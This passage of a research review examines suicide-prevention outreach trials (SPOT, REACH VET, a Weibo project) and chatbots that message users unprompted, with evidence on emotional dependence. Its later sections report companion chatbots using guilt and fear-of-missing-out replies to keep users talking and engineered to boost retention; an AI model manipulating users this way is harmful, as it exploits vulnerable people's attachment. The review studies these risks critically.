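To test a mechanism properly, researchers would need to name it in advance and measure it before, during and after the contact. If the messages work by making people feel supported, recipients should first feel more supported, and those whose feelings changed most should later make fewer suicide attempts. Some doubt would remain, because people who were recovering anyway might also feel more supported. Randomly assigning people to messages with different content, such as simple goodwill or a list of services, would give stronger evidence.

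### What guidelines recommend

The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense released their current joint guideline in May 2024, according to the Military Health System's *Clinical Practice Guideline Updated for Service Members and Veterans at Risk* (2024). To reduce suicide attempts, the guideline suggests sending patients periodic caring communications, such as letters or texts, in addition to usual care for 12 months after a hospital stay related to suicide risk. Guideline Central's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* lists this recommendation as "Weak for." That is one step above the guideline's rating of lithium for patients with mood disorders, which it neither recommends nor advises against because there is too little evidence.

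The previous version, from 2019, covered more outcomes. NursingCenter's *Guideline Summary Suicide Risk Assessment* (2023) describes it as saying that letters or postcards sent within 12 to 24 months of a psychiatric hospital stay might reduce suicide attempts, ideation and deaths. The 2024 recommendation mentions only attempts. This fits Skopp and colleagues' finding of fewer attempts in the first year but no clear effect on deaths.

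Summaries for doctors can make the advice sound firmer than it is. *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (2025), a synopsis in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, lists periodic communications after suicide attempts among the recommended strategies. In a summary for family doctors with the same title, Arnold (2025) states that contact by text or mail after a hospital stay reduces attempts, without using the word "weak." Arnold adds that contact may not help people discharged from an emergency department. Homan and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups of patients, but they had too few trials to rule one out.

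British guidance puts more weight on face-to-face care. Homan and colleagues report that NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, recommends safety planning. According to Quinlivan and colleagues, clinical guidelines also call for a psychosocial assessment and psychological therapy after self-harm, though patients often struggle to get either. Milner and colleagues report that NICE guidance from 2011 highlighted brief contact as a cheap option that might reduce repeat self-harm.

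The best argument for recommending contact despite mixed evidence is its low cost. The Newcastle program cost under 15 Australian dollars per person. At that price, preventing one person from attempting suicide again would cost less than 900 dollars if the odds ratio is really 0.87 and 15% of people would otherwise make another attempt. If the odds ratio is 0.95, the estimate for high-income countries, it would cost about 2,300 dollars, which is still cheap compared with a hospital stay. A health service could reasonably send the cards for some chance of a benefit, even though there is a good chance that they do nothing.

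The 2015 meta-analysis also described contact as cheap and unlikely to do harm, but it recommended large trials before routine use. Waiting makes such trials easier, because once every hospital sends messages, researchers can no longer easily find a comparison group that gets none. A hospital could start sending messages and still test them by introducing them in stages and choosing at random which patients receive them first.

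The US guideline recommends caring communications for patients leaving the hospital, in addition to their usual care. That recommendation does not cover someone who has told only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and who may have no usual care.

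## Outreach to people picked out by screening or an algorithm, 2007 to 2026

Most people in the trials so far had come to a hospital after a suicide attempt or contacted a crisis line, so their risk was already known. An AI system that writes to users based on their conversations would have to infer it. Three large programs have chosen people in a similar way. Four US health systems wrote to patients because of one answer on a depression questionnaire. The VA contacts the veterans whom a statistical model ranks as most at risk, and researchers in China messaged social media users whose comments their software had flagged. Only the US health systems tested their outreach in a randomized trial. One of the two interventions they tested made no clear difference, and people offered the other harmed themselves more often than people offered neither.

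### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

Gregory Simon, Susan Shortreed and colleagues report the SPOT trial in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). They randomized 18,882 people between 2015 and 2018, eight times as many as the greeting-card trial in Tehran.

Clinics in the four health systems routinely gave patients the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm. Each week a computer program found the adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and randomly assigned a third of them to each of two outreach programs and the rest to usual care. About half had filled in the questionnaire at a mental health clinic and the rest in general medical care. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus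 care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), reports that in earlier research about 4% of people who gave these answers attempted suicide within 18 months.

The trial used a Zelen design, so the team never contacted the usual-care group. Everyone else was due a message through the patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their clinic. It expressed concern, described the program and explained that the patient could decline. People who did not answer got a reminder, then up to two more rounds of invitations over the next eight weeks. Clinicians with master's degrees ran both programs, which lasted up to a year:

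- In care management, patients regularly filled in an online questionnaire about their suicide risk. The care manager used the score to recommend how soon they should see someone: within a month for a score of 1, for example, or within two business days for a score of 5. The care manager also informed the patient's own clinicians and helped arrange the visit.
- In skills training, patients used an online program that taught four skills from dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a structured treatment that has reduced repeat self-harm. Two of the skills involved observing thoughts and emotions without judging them, one was acting against the urge that a painful emotion brings, and one was slow breathing. A coach sent encouragement after each visit and reminders to people who stayed away.

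The SPOT messages were check-ins but not caring contacts, because they asked the patient to join a program, complete a questionnaire or practice a skill. Motto had deliberately avoided such requests, so SPOT does not show that simple messages of goodwill fail. Its messages were more like those of a chatbot that asks how a user is feeling, scores the answer and suggests a breathing exercise.

Fewer than half of the patients took part at all, as Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, reported:

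| | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined the invitation | 21.6% | 12.8% |
| Did not respond to three invitations | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| Took part at least once | 30.9% | 38.8% |
| Took part beyond 3 months | 25.9% | 12.3% |
| Took part beyond 9 months | 16.8% | 1.9% |

(The remaining 3% to 4% never got an invitation, mostly because staff judged them too ill to take part.)

The primary outcome was the time to a first episode of self-harm, fatal or not, over 18 months. The researchers found these episodes in medical records and state death records and counted 540, of which 45 were deaths:

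| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| People with self-harm | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio, all self-harm | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, death or hospital admission only | | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) |
| Hazard ratio, including possible self-harm | | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) |

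The intervals are 97.5% intervals, slightly wider than usual, because the team made two comparisons with the same usual-care group. The percentages are higher than the raw counts would give, presumably because they allow for people who left their health plan before 18 months. (The abstract prints 3.27% for usual care too, but the 3.10% in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) fits the counts.)

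The care management result is more informative than most null results in this field. Health system leaders had told the researchers they were unlikely to adopt a program unless it cut the risk by about 25%. The confidence interval excludes any reduction larger than 16%, so a 25% reduction is very unlikely, though a smaller benefit is possible.

About 8 more people in every 1,000 harmed themselves when offered skills training than under usual care. The confidence interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference, so the true increase could be much smaller. The program was built from a proven treatment and had trained coaches, but it did not reduce self-harm and may well have increased it.

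### Why self-harm might have risen

Simon and Shortreed first considered whether they had made a simple mistake, such as mixing up the groups' labels. They then considered whether only recorded self-harm had increased, since people in touch with a coach might be more likely to go to a hospital or tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate.

The researchers had planned two checks for this problem. They first counted only deaths and hospital admissions, because people have less choice about seeking care for severe injuries. The hazard ratio for skills training was 1.34, no smaller than before, though less precise. They then added injuries and poisonings that might have been self-harm but that the records did not confirm, and the ratio fell to 1.17. Better recording in the skills group could explain that fall, but so could accidents in the wider count, which would dilute a real effect. Recording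 may therefore explain some of the increase, but the checks give no strong reason to think it explains all of it.

The researchers also compared people by how much they took part. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), the risk of self-harm was lowest among people who declined the offer, intermediate among those who never replied and those who took part for more than three months, and highest among those who started a program and stopped within three months. The pattern was the same in both programs.

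This could explain why the two programs had different results. In skills training, 1,649 people (26% of the group) took part only in the first three months, compared with 315 (5%) in care management. The skills group had about 43 more people with self-harm than the usual-care rate would predict, or 26 for every 1,000 early dropouts. If dropping out of care management did the same harm, that group would have had about 8 extra people with self-harm. It had about 9, though chance alone could easily produce a difference that size between groups this large.

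The pattern also can't show that starting and stopping caused the self-harm, because nobody was randomly assigned to stop. Patients in the worst distress may have been desperate enough to try the program but too unwell to continue. The self-harm may also have come before people stopped. Someone hospitalized in the second month may never log in again, and anyone who died that early could not have become a long-term participant. A fair comparison would need the people in the usual-care group who would have started and quit, and there is no way to identify them. Simon and colleagues warned in their protocol, years before the results, that a comparison based on participation "would certainly be biased." The overall hazard ratio of 1.29 avoids this problem because it compares the groups as randomized.

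The researchers' main explanation for the increase is that some patients may have been dissatisfied with such limited help and "become more discouraged" (quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*). A person who seeks help for suicidal thoughts and gets only a few videos may conclude that nothing will work.

Simon also blamed the lack of feedback. He told the NIH Collaboratory that without feedback a team cannot know how a patient is taking its messages, and that it should not keep writing to someone who finds them unhelpful. In skills training, people who stopped visiting the program were supposed to get a reminder every month, and later every two months, for up to a year. Those reminders may have annoyed people or made them feel they were failing at one more thing, but the trial did not test the reminders separately. A chatbot gets some feedback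 from each reply, but it would know as little as the coaches did about a user who doesn't reply.

In their slides, Simon and Shortreed asked whether they had skipped a step. Earlier trials of DBT and similar therapies had enrolled a few hundred volunteers who wanted treatment and given them many sessions with a therapist. SPOT then offered a far weaker version to thousands of people who had not asked for help. The Mental Elf similarly criticizes the researchers for taking four skills out of a larger treatment and delivering them without any meetings in person.

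In an editorial accompanying the trial, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University suggested that the problem may have been how the programs were delivered rather than the therapies behind them, Psychiatric News Alert reports. They also questioned the choice of patients, according to psychiatrist Gratzer's blog, *From the Editor*. They argued that the trial was probably too small to detect an effect, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves and only 2.5% of the sample had a history of self-harm.

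The criticism about size is weak, since the trial recorded 540 people with self-harm and could rule out the benefit that health systems wanted. The 2.5% may also be misleading. Simon and Shortreed give a similar figure, but it covers only self-harm recorded in the past year, so some of the others may have harmed themselves earlier. The choice of patients is a more reasonable concern, because a program that helps the few people at highest risk could look ineffective on average. The researchers found no significant difference in effect between people with low and high predicted risk, though those estimates were imprecise.

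*Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, notes that everyone in the trial already had access to specialist mental health care. The results might differ for people without it, such as someone who has told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. They might gain more from outreach because they have nothing else, or be more discouraged if the chatbot's suggestion is all they are offered.

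### A warning that came and went

An independent board reviewed SPOT's data three times a year for signs of harm, but an ethics board had ruled that these reviews could not include people who had actively refused a program. Those people turned out to have the lowest risk, so leaving them out of the outreach groups while similar people stayed in the usual-care group made the programs look more dangerous than they were.

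In spring 2019, the analysis crossed the threshold for a warning. The programmers then had permission to add the people who had refused, and when they did, the difference dropped below the threshold. The safety board recommended that the trial continue. The final analysis included everyone and still found more self-harm in the skills group.

Simon and Shortreed concluded that safety reviews should cover everyone who has been randomized. Similarly, a company that lets users turn check-ins off should include those users in its safety reviews. If it follows only the users who left check-ins on, it will be comparing a selected group with everybody else.

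### REACH VET

The VA's REACH VET program uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days from medical records. Every month, the model scores everyone who has used VA care in the past two years, based on their diagnoses, medication, use of care, earlier suicide attempts and personal characteristics such as age, and flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of 141 facilities (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*). That came to about 6,800 patients a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

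The software only makes the list. A coordinator at each facility passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review each veteran's treatment, get in touch and offer changes such as a safety plan, closer monitoring or help with coping. By December 2018, clinicians were trying to contact 86% of flagged patients and reaching 71% of those they tried, or about 61% of all flagged patients.

The VA did not randomize anyone, and a simple comparison of patients before and after they were flagged would be badly misleading. The model flags people partly because of a recent attempt or hospital stay, so many of them are at their worst at that moment and would improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore used two further comparisons. They looked at patients just below the cutoff, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, and they applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the program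 existed. For suicide attempts, the share of patients with a recorded attempt changed as follows between the six months before the flag and the six months after it:

| | Top 0.1% | Just below the cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program (2014 to 2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the program (2017 to 2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Attempts fell by 7 percentage points among the highest-risk patients even when no program existed. The program's estimated effect is the difference between the last two figures, a fall of 2 percentage points. McCarthy and colleagues emphasize the 5-point fall they got after adjusting for age and sex. The groups differed only slightly in age and sex, which doesn't obviously explain why the adjustment more than doubled the effect, so the smaller figure seems safer. Attempts and most other outcomes were also trending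 slightly differently between the groups before anyone was flagged. On the other hand, clinicians who watch patients more closely may learn of more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

Flagged patients completed about 30 more outpatient appointments per 100 people over six months than expected from the comparisons. They also missed a slightly smaller share of their appointments, had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people, and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

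The evaluation found no fall in deaths by suicide. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients before the program (0.25%). Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, followed more patients for longer. The hazard ratio for suicide was 1.18 after six months (interval 0.83 to 1.69), 1.25 after a year (0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 after two years (0.68 to 1.24). None differs significantly from 1, and the researchers estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

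REACH VET is another case where recorded attempts fell but deaths did not. Dent and colleagues suggest that the program may work better for the kind of patient who survives an attempt. People who die by suicide tend to be older, male and in worse physical health than people who make nonfatal attempts. The fall in attempts may also be partly an artifact of the comparison, since the groups' trends already differed.

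The program could not greatly reduce suicides among all VA patients even if it prevented every suicide among those it flagged. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. Only 0.05% of the patients it flagged, or one in 2,000, died by suicide.

The model did better among veterans involved in the criminal legal system, though it still missed 82.4% of deaths. Researchers have since tried retraining it for this group. In 2021, these veterans had a suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000, compared with about 40 for other VA patients.

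### Direct messages on Weibo

Questionnaires and medical records cover only people who are already in care. *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to reach others through Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. After a Weibo user died by suicide in 2012, more than a million comments accumulated under her last post, many from people who were suicidal themselves.

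Five psychology postgraduates read 27,007 of these comments and labeled about 10% as showing suicidal thoughts or behavior. The team used the labels to train a model, which then screened new comments from July 2017 to July 2018. It flagged 24,727 of 387,823 comments. The team sent a direct message for every flagged comment, so the 12,486 people who wrote them got two messages each on average.

The message offered sympathy and encouragement, listed hospitals and hotlines, and linked to a questionnaire. It also told people they could reply to reach a counselor. The team had developed the wording in an earlier interview and survey study, *Designing Microblog Direct Messages to Engage Social Media Users With Suicide Ideation*. Twelve counselors answered the replies and tried to steer people toward professional help. Their average age was 23, and they had three hours of training for the project.

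Of the people messaged, 5,542 (44%) responded: 4,318 completed the questionnaire, 2,321 wrote back, and 1,097 did both. That is a high rate for an unexpected message from strangers, especially one about suicide. Of those who wrote back, 97% were in contact with a counselor for five days or less.

The project reached people whom other services had missed. In the 1,403 questionnaires that the team judged valid, about 90% of respondents reported thoughts of death or self-harm, 66% had never had psychological treatment, and 52% had not sought help from anyone. But people whom the model had flagged by mistake probably had less reason to answer, so the 90% is weak evidence of how accurate the flags were.

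Liu and colleagues report that 69% of respondents found the approach acceptable. That figure comes from 968 people, or 8% of those messaged. The researchers also counted a rating of 4, the neutral midpoint of the seven-point scale, or higher as acceptance, and the average rating was 4.35. The 56% who never responded may have been indifferent, grateful or upset. An AI company would most need to understand this group, because most of the people it contacts may not answer either.

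The researchers had no control group and did not measure suicide attempts or deaths. Too few people completed the questionnaire for the team to measure depression again a month later, so they compared people's posts in the months before and after contact with a counselor. Death-related words fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of the words in those posts. Words about the future rose by a statistically significant amount, though the published averages before and after are both 0.34%. The team had picked these people because of something they wrote at a bad moment, so they might well have written about death less often a month later without any message, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. REACH VET's figures from before the program show how large such natural improvement can be.

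### How the three programs compare

| | SPOT | REACH VET | Weibo project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts | Veterans in the top 0.1% of predicted risk | People who commented under one user's last message |
| Basis for choosing them | Their own answer to a question about such thoughts | A model using medical records | A model using their comments |
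| Sender | A clinician they had not met, through the patient portal | A clinician at their own facility | A research team, with counselors answering replies |
| Offer | Risk questionnaires and referrals, or online skills training | A review of their treatment, a safety plan and other changes in care | Sympathy, sources of help and short-term counseling |
| Response | 31% and 39% took part | About 61% reached by late 2018 | 44% responded |
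| Comparison | Random assignment, with a group never contacted | Similar patients before the program and just below the cutoff | None |
| Result | No clear effect of care management, more self-harm with skills training | Fewer recorded attempts, no clear change in deaths | Slightly fewer words about death |

The results look more favorable where the comparison was weaker, which is a reason not to rank the programs by them. If the Weibo team had tested skills training with its own method, it might have recorded good response rates and improvement over time, because people tend to recover from a crisis. SPOT's researchers could detect the possible harm only because they had a large group that they sent nothing to.

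REACH VET may have done better on suicide attempts than SPOT because its clinicians could change a patient's treatment themselves. SPOT's care managers could only recommend changes to others, and they worked mainly by online message. But the two programs also differed in their patients and in how researchers measured the results, so this explanation is a guess. A trial could test it by flagging people with one model and randomly assigning them to an automated message, a call from a clinician who can change their care, or neither.

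SPOT is the most relevant of the three to a chatbot that offers coping exercises. Users can start such an exercise in seconds and quit just as easily, so many would probably resemble the patients who began skills training and soon stopped. A company that measured only how many users opened the message or tried the exercise would have judged skills training the better program, because 39% of patients tried it, compared with 31% for care management.

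## AI systems that message first, and the risk of dependence, 2023 to 2026

The coaches in the SPOT trial sent reminders on a fixed schedule, and the Weibo team sent everyone much the same message. A chatbot built on a large language model can instead write to each user about something they said the day before. Researchers have tried this in small studies, mostly with students, and some companies have done it to keep people using their products. No published trial of check-ins written by a language model appears to have counted suicide attempts or deaths. There is more evidence about emotional dependence, a risk that hardly arises with postcards. It means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other people.

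### How a chatbot comes to write first

A language model produces text only when another program calls it. A chatbot that writes first therefore needs software that stores past conversations, picks a moment, requests a message and sometimes holds it back. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ComPeer*, describe one such system in detail. They built it for stressed Chinese university students, using OpenAI's GPT-4, and it works as follows:

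1. The software saves every exchange. When the user writes, it gives the model up to 20 recent messages and searches older ones for relevant passages.
2. After five minutes of silence, the software treats the conversation as over. The model looks for something worth raising again, such as an illness, a bad mood, a difficulty or a plan, and picks a time later that day. At midnight it reviews the whole day's conversations and drafts a schedule for the next day.
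3. At the scheduled time, the software checks whether to go ahead. The model has scored the event's importance from 0 to 1, and the software draws a random number and proceeds only if the score is higher. An event scored 0.8 therefore leads to a message 80% of the time. If the user has left the last message unanswered, the software holds back anything else planned for the next three hours.
4. The model chooses a form of support, such as reassurance or a question, and writes the message in the voice of a character that the student has helped design.

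In the researchers' example, a student says at 7 p.m. that he is nervous about a presentation. At 10 p.m., ComPeer sends a message asking how the slides are going and telling him to get some rest.

The limits in the third step came from testers' complaints about an earlier version, which sent 6.6 messages a day. They found this exhausting, especially when a second message arrived before they had answered the first. The final version sent about 2.4 a day.

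The software still made mistakes that would matter more with someone at risk of suicide. Two conversations about the same problem could lead to two check-ins about it. If a student said they were busy and wanted fewer messages, the software recorded only that they had replied, and the next message could go out as planned. If a student did not reply, the software paused for three hours and did nothing else, because it could not distinguish a student who was asleep from one in a crisis.

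### Three kinds of product

In 2025 Business Insider reported on training documents for Project Omni, Meta's project to teach custom chatbots to send follow-up messages. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, a bot could write first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and had to stop if the user ignored it. It was also supposed to avoid emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of these features were already public.

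The project was meant to help "improve re-engagement and user retention," according to the documents quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. In a sample message, a movie-themed bot writes that it "wanted to check in" about the user's favorite soundtracks, the same words a nurse might use to begin a phone call to a patient after a suicide attempt.

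Meta's limits protect users from pestering, but they would also rule out some of the most useful check-ins. A bot could not message someone who had talked to it every day and then gone silent for three weeks. It also could never send a second message to someone who ignored the first, whereas Motto's team kept writing to people who did not answer.

Companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal relationships, can send messages that put more pressure on the user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that make it hard for users to leave, describes a participant whose companion sent occasional messages. The participant suspected that the messages were partly the platform's way of getting them to chat, but still felt that the companion might be afraid of being ignored. Evidently, a person can recognize a commercial motive and still feel responsible for the sender.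 Other companions in the study said they needed their users, or suggested that users' families would not understand them.

The South Korean company Naver developed CareCall, an AI system that phones socially isolated people to ask how they are. Staff monitor the calls on behalf of a public service, so CareCall is closer to the phone calls in the earlier trials than to Meta's bots. Jo and colleagues interviewed and observed 34 users, staff and developers for a 2023 study, and reported that the calls eased loneliness and reduced the workload of public health staff. In 2024 they analyzed 1,252 call logs and found that people said more about their health when the system remembered earlier calls, although its memory also raised privacy concerns. Neither study measured suicidal behavior.

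### What the trials tested

The ComPeer study is the clearest test of messaging first because it compared the chatbot with an otherwise similar one that only replied. The researchers randomly assigned 12 students to each version and asked everyone to chat at least once a day for a week. On a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, both groups began at about 24. The ComPeer group ended at 19.8 and the other group at 17.2. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the unprompted messages reduced stress.

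Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ComPeer was better at making students feel relieved over time. Daily relief ratings averaged 4.77 out of 7 in both groups, but they rose during the week with ComPeer and fell slightly without it. The published statistics are consistent with an analysis of 14 daily group averages, which would ignore differences between individual students. The same analysis also found that ComPeer users felt less and less helped as the week went on, compared with the other group. One student said they had come to take ComPeer's care for granted.

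The chatbot's messages increased use. Students with ComPeer had nearly 20 conversations in the week, compared with fewer than 11 in the other group. They started fewer conversations themselves (7.8 compared with 10.6), but had about 12 more after messages from the chatbot. Stress fell no further than in the other group, so a company that tracked only conversations would have overestimated the feature's benefit.

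About 60% of ComPeer's 202 messages described the character's invented life, such as its breakfast or a trip to karaoke. Students tended to be more satisfied with messages about their own lives, though the difference was not statistically significant. Three students said hearing about the character's hard work made them more anxious, and three said the messages sometimes disturbed them. A person who is suicidal could find a cheerful report of somebody else's day much harder to read.

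The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* summarizes a larger trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to Therabot or a waitlist. For four weeks, the Therabot group got a daily prompt to use the chatbot, and for the next four they could use it without prompts. Their symptoms improved more than the waitlist group's at both four and eight weeks.

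Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure is the change within one group, and people on a waitlist often improve too, so the chatbot's effect is smaller. Therabot prompted users to chat, but they also started conversations themselves when they needed to talk. Everyone with access to Therabot got the prompts, so the trial cannot show whether the prompts helped. Testing this would have required giving everyone the chatbot and randomly assigning half of them to get prompts.

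Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. With 106 people assigned to the chatbot, there was about one safety intervention for every seven users. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's responses after it sent them and contacted users to correct errors. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, and the trial did not test what a company would be offering if it removed the staff.

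*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a trial of the well-being app Flourish, is less relevant than its title suggests, because "proactive" here means building up well-being before problems develop. The researchers randomly assigned 486 US students to the app or a waitlist for six weeks and told the app group to use it at least twice a week. Each session began with a question about the student's mood, followed by a conversation with a chatbot and suggested activities, many of them involving other people.

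Students given the Flourish app reported more positive feelings and a larger drop in loneliness than the waitlist group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not clearly change. The favorable results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after the common correction for testing about a dozen outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Such an app may modestly improve students' well-being, but the trial did not test unrequested messages or select participants for being at risk.

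Researchers often exclude the people for whom a check-in would matter most. In a pilot study of another chatbot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automated safety alert. Clinicians reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough for a phone call. But the study excluded higher-risk users, such as people with suicidal thoughts, so it provides little evidence of how often a service for them would need to call.

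A low number of reported harms is also weak evidence of safety if nobody is looking for harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the research, found only two studies that reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none that defined what would count as one for a chatbot. The SPOT researchers detected a possible rise in self-harm because they decided in advance what to count and searched the medical records of everyone they had randomized.

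The trials were also far too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts. Recruiting enough people is very hard for a hospital but should be feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Evidence on dependence

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's behavior can cause attachment comes from Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In randomized trials with 3,532 people, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it behaved like a friend rather than a tool. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, but showed more signs of attachment to them and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

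The researchers describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking," a pattern also associated with addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effect on attachment, so a chatbot can create attachment without being effusive. A month of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. Because the researchers randomized how the model behaved, the difference in attachment can't be explained by lonelier people choosing friendlier chatbots. However, the trials did not test whether unprompted messages strengthen attachment.

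In a 2025 trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little consistent difference to loneliness or dependence. The best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this correlation doesn't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

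For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used guilt, the fear of missing out or similar tactics to keep the user talking. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

These experiments randomized the reply, so they are good evidence that a single message can prolong a conversation. They did not follow people long enough to measure dependence. Flourish was the only app in which the researchers found none of the tactics, and De Freitas, as noted above, advises Flourish and owns shares in it. The result may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the comparison.

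The rest of the evidence is correlational or comes from users' own accounts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users in a similar study ranked it below all their human relationships. The difference may come from the products or from the people who choose them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes research that sorted companion users into types, including "satisfied dependents," who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Researchers who measured only loneliness would have concluded that these users were doing well.

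Some users' accounts illustrate severe dependence. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, one user described "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people." Another woke up to find the site unavailable and had a panic attack. Such accounts cannot show how common the problem is, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them.

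In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It estimated that the same share of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but did not report how many people were in both groups. The overlap matters for check-ins because the users who most need one may also be those whom another message from the chatbot could harm.

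### Why a letter is hard to depend on

Caring contacts are so infrequent that they give people very little to depend on. The table compares how often several programs sent messages. Both chatbot trials lasted less than a year, so their figures are projected to a full year at the same rate.

| Program | Messages in the first year | What happens if the recipient replies |
|---|---|---|
| Motto's letters | 8 | The next letter includes an answer |
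| Comtois' texts to soldiers and Marines | 11 | A clinician answers |
| SPRING's one-way texts | 25 | The system blocks the reply |
| Therabot's daily prompts | 365 | A conversation with the chatbot |
| ComPeer | About 880 | A conversation with the chatbot |

At ComPeer's rate, a person would receive more messages in four days than Motto's patients received in their first year. The chatbot's immediate replies matter even more than the number of messages. Someone who reads a letter at night can't continue the conversation right away, but someone who answers a chatbot gets a response in seconds and can keep going all night. Each exchange may bring a little relief, which gives the person a reason to start another.

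Motto's letters also followed a fixed schedule, so patients could not get more of them by feeling worse. ComPeer was more likely to send a message about an event that its model rated as important, and the researchers expected the model to rate distress above everyday plans. A user might gradually learn that despair brings more attention than a good day does. No trial has tested this, but researchers could do so by comparing a fixed schedule with one that responds to mood.

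Ending the messages can hurt users too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who was disappointed when a companion stopped making affectionate gestures: "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you." *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users felt intense loss when the company changed the product. A company that starts sending check-ins should therefore decide how they will end. One simple model is Motto's schedule, in which the letters became less frequent over five years.

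Despite these differences, it may sometimes be right for a chatbot to write first. A person who withdraws from friends and family may also stop opening an app, and a system that only replies cannot help them then. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, one user was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else." For someone in that position, some dependence on a chatbot might be acceptable if it helps them get through a dangerous week.

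The argument is strongest if the message leads the person to somebody else, and much weaker if it mainly leads to more conversation with the chatbot, because the user is then still isolated once the week is over. A company could also stay closer to Motto's letters by sending, a few times a year, a short message that gives a number for human help and does not open a chat window when tapped.

### Telling care from retention

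The wording of a message often won't reveal its purpose, because "I wanted to check in" can serve either one. It is more useful to look at what the company measures and what happens after the message:

| Measure | More consistent with care | More consistent with retention |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with friends, family or services | Rises compared with similar users who got no message | Stays flat or falls while use of the app rises |
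| Time spent in the app | The company accepts a fall | The company drops messages that reduce it |
| Frequency of messages | Falls as the user recovers | Rises when the user starts to lose interest |
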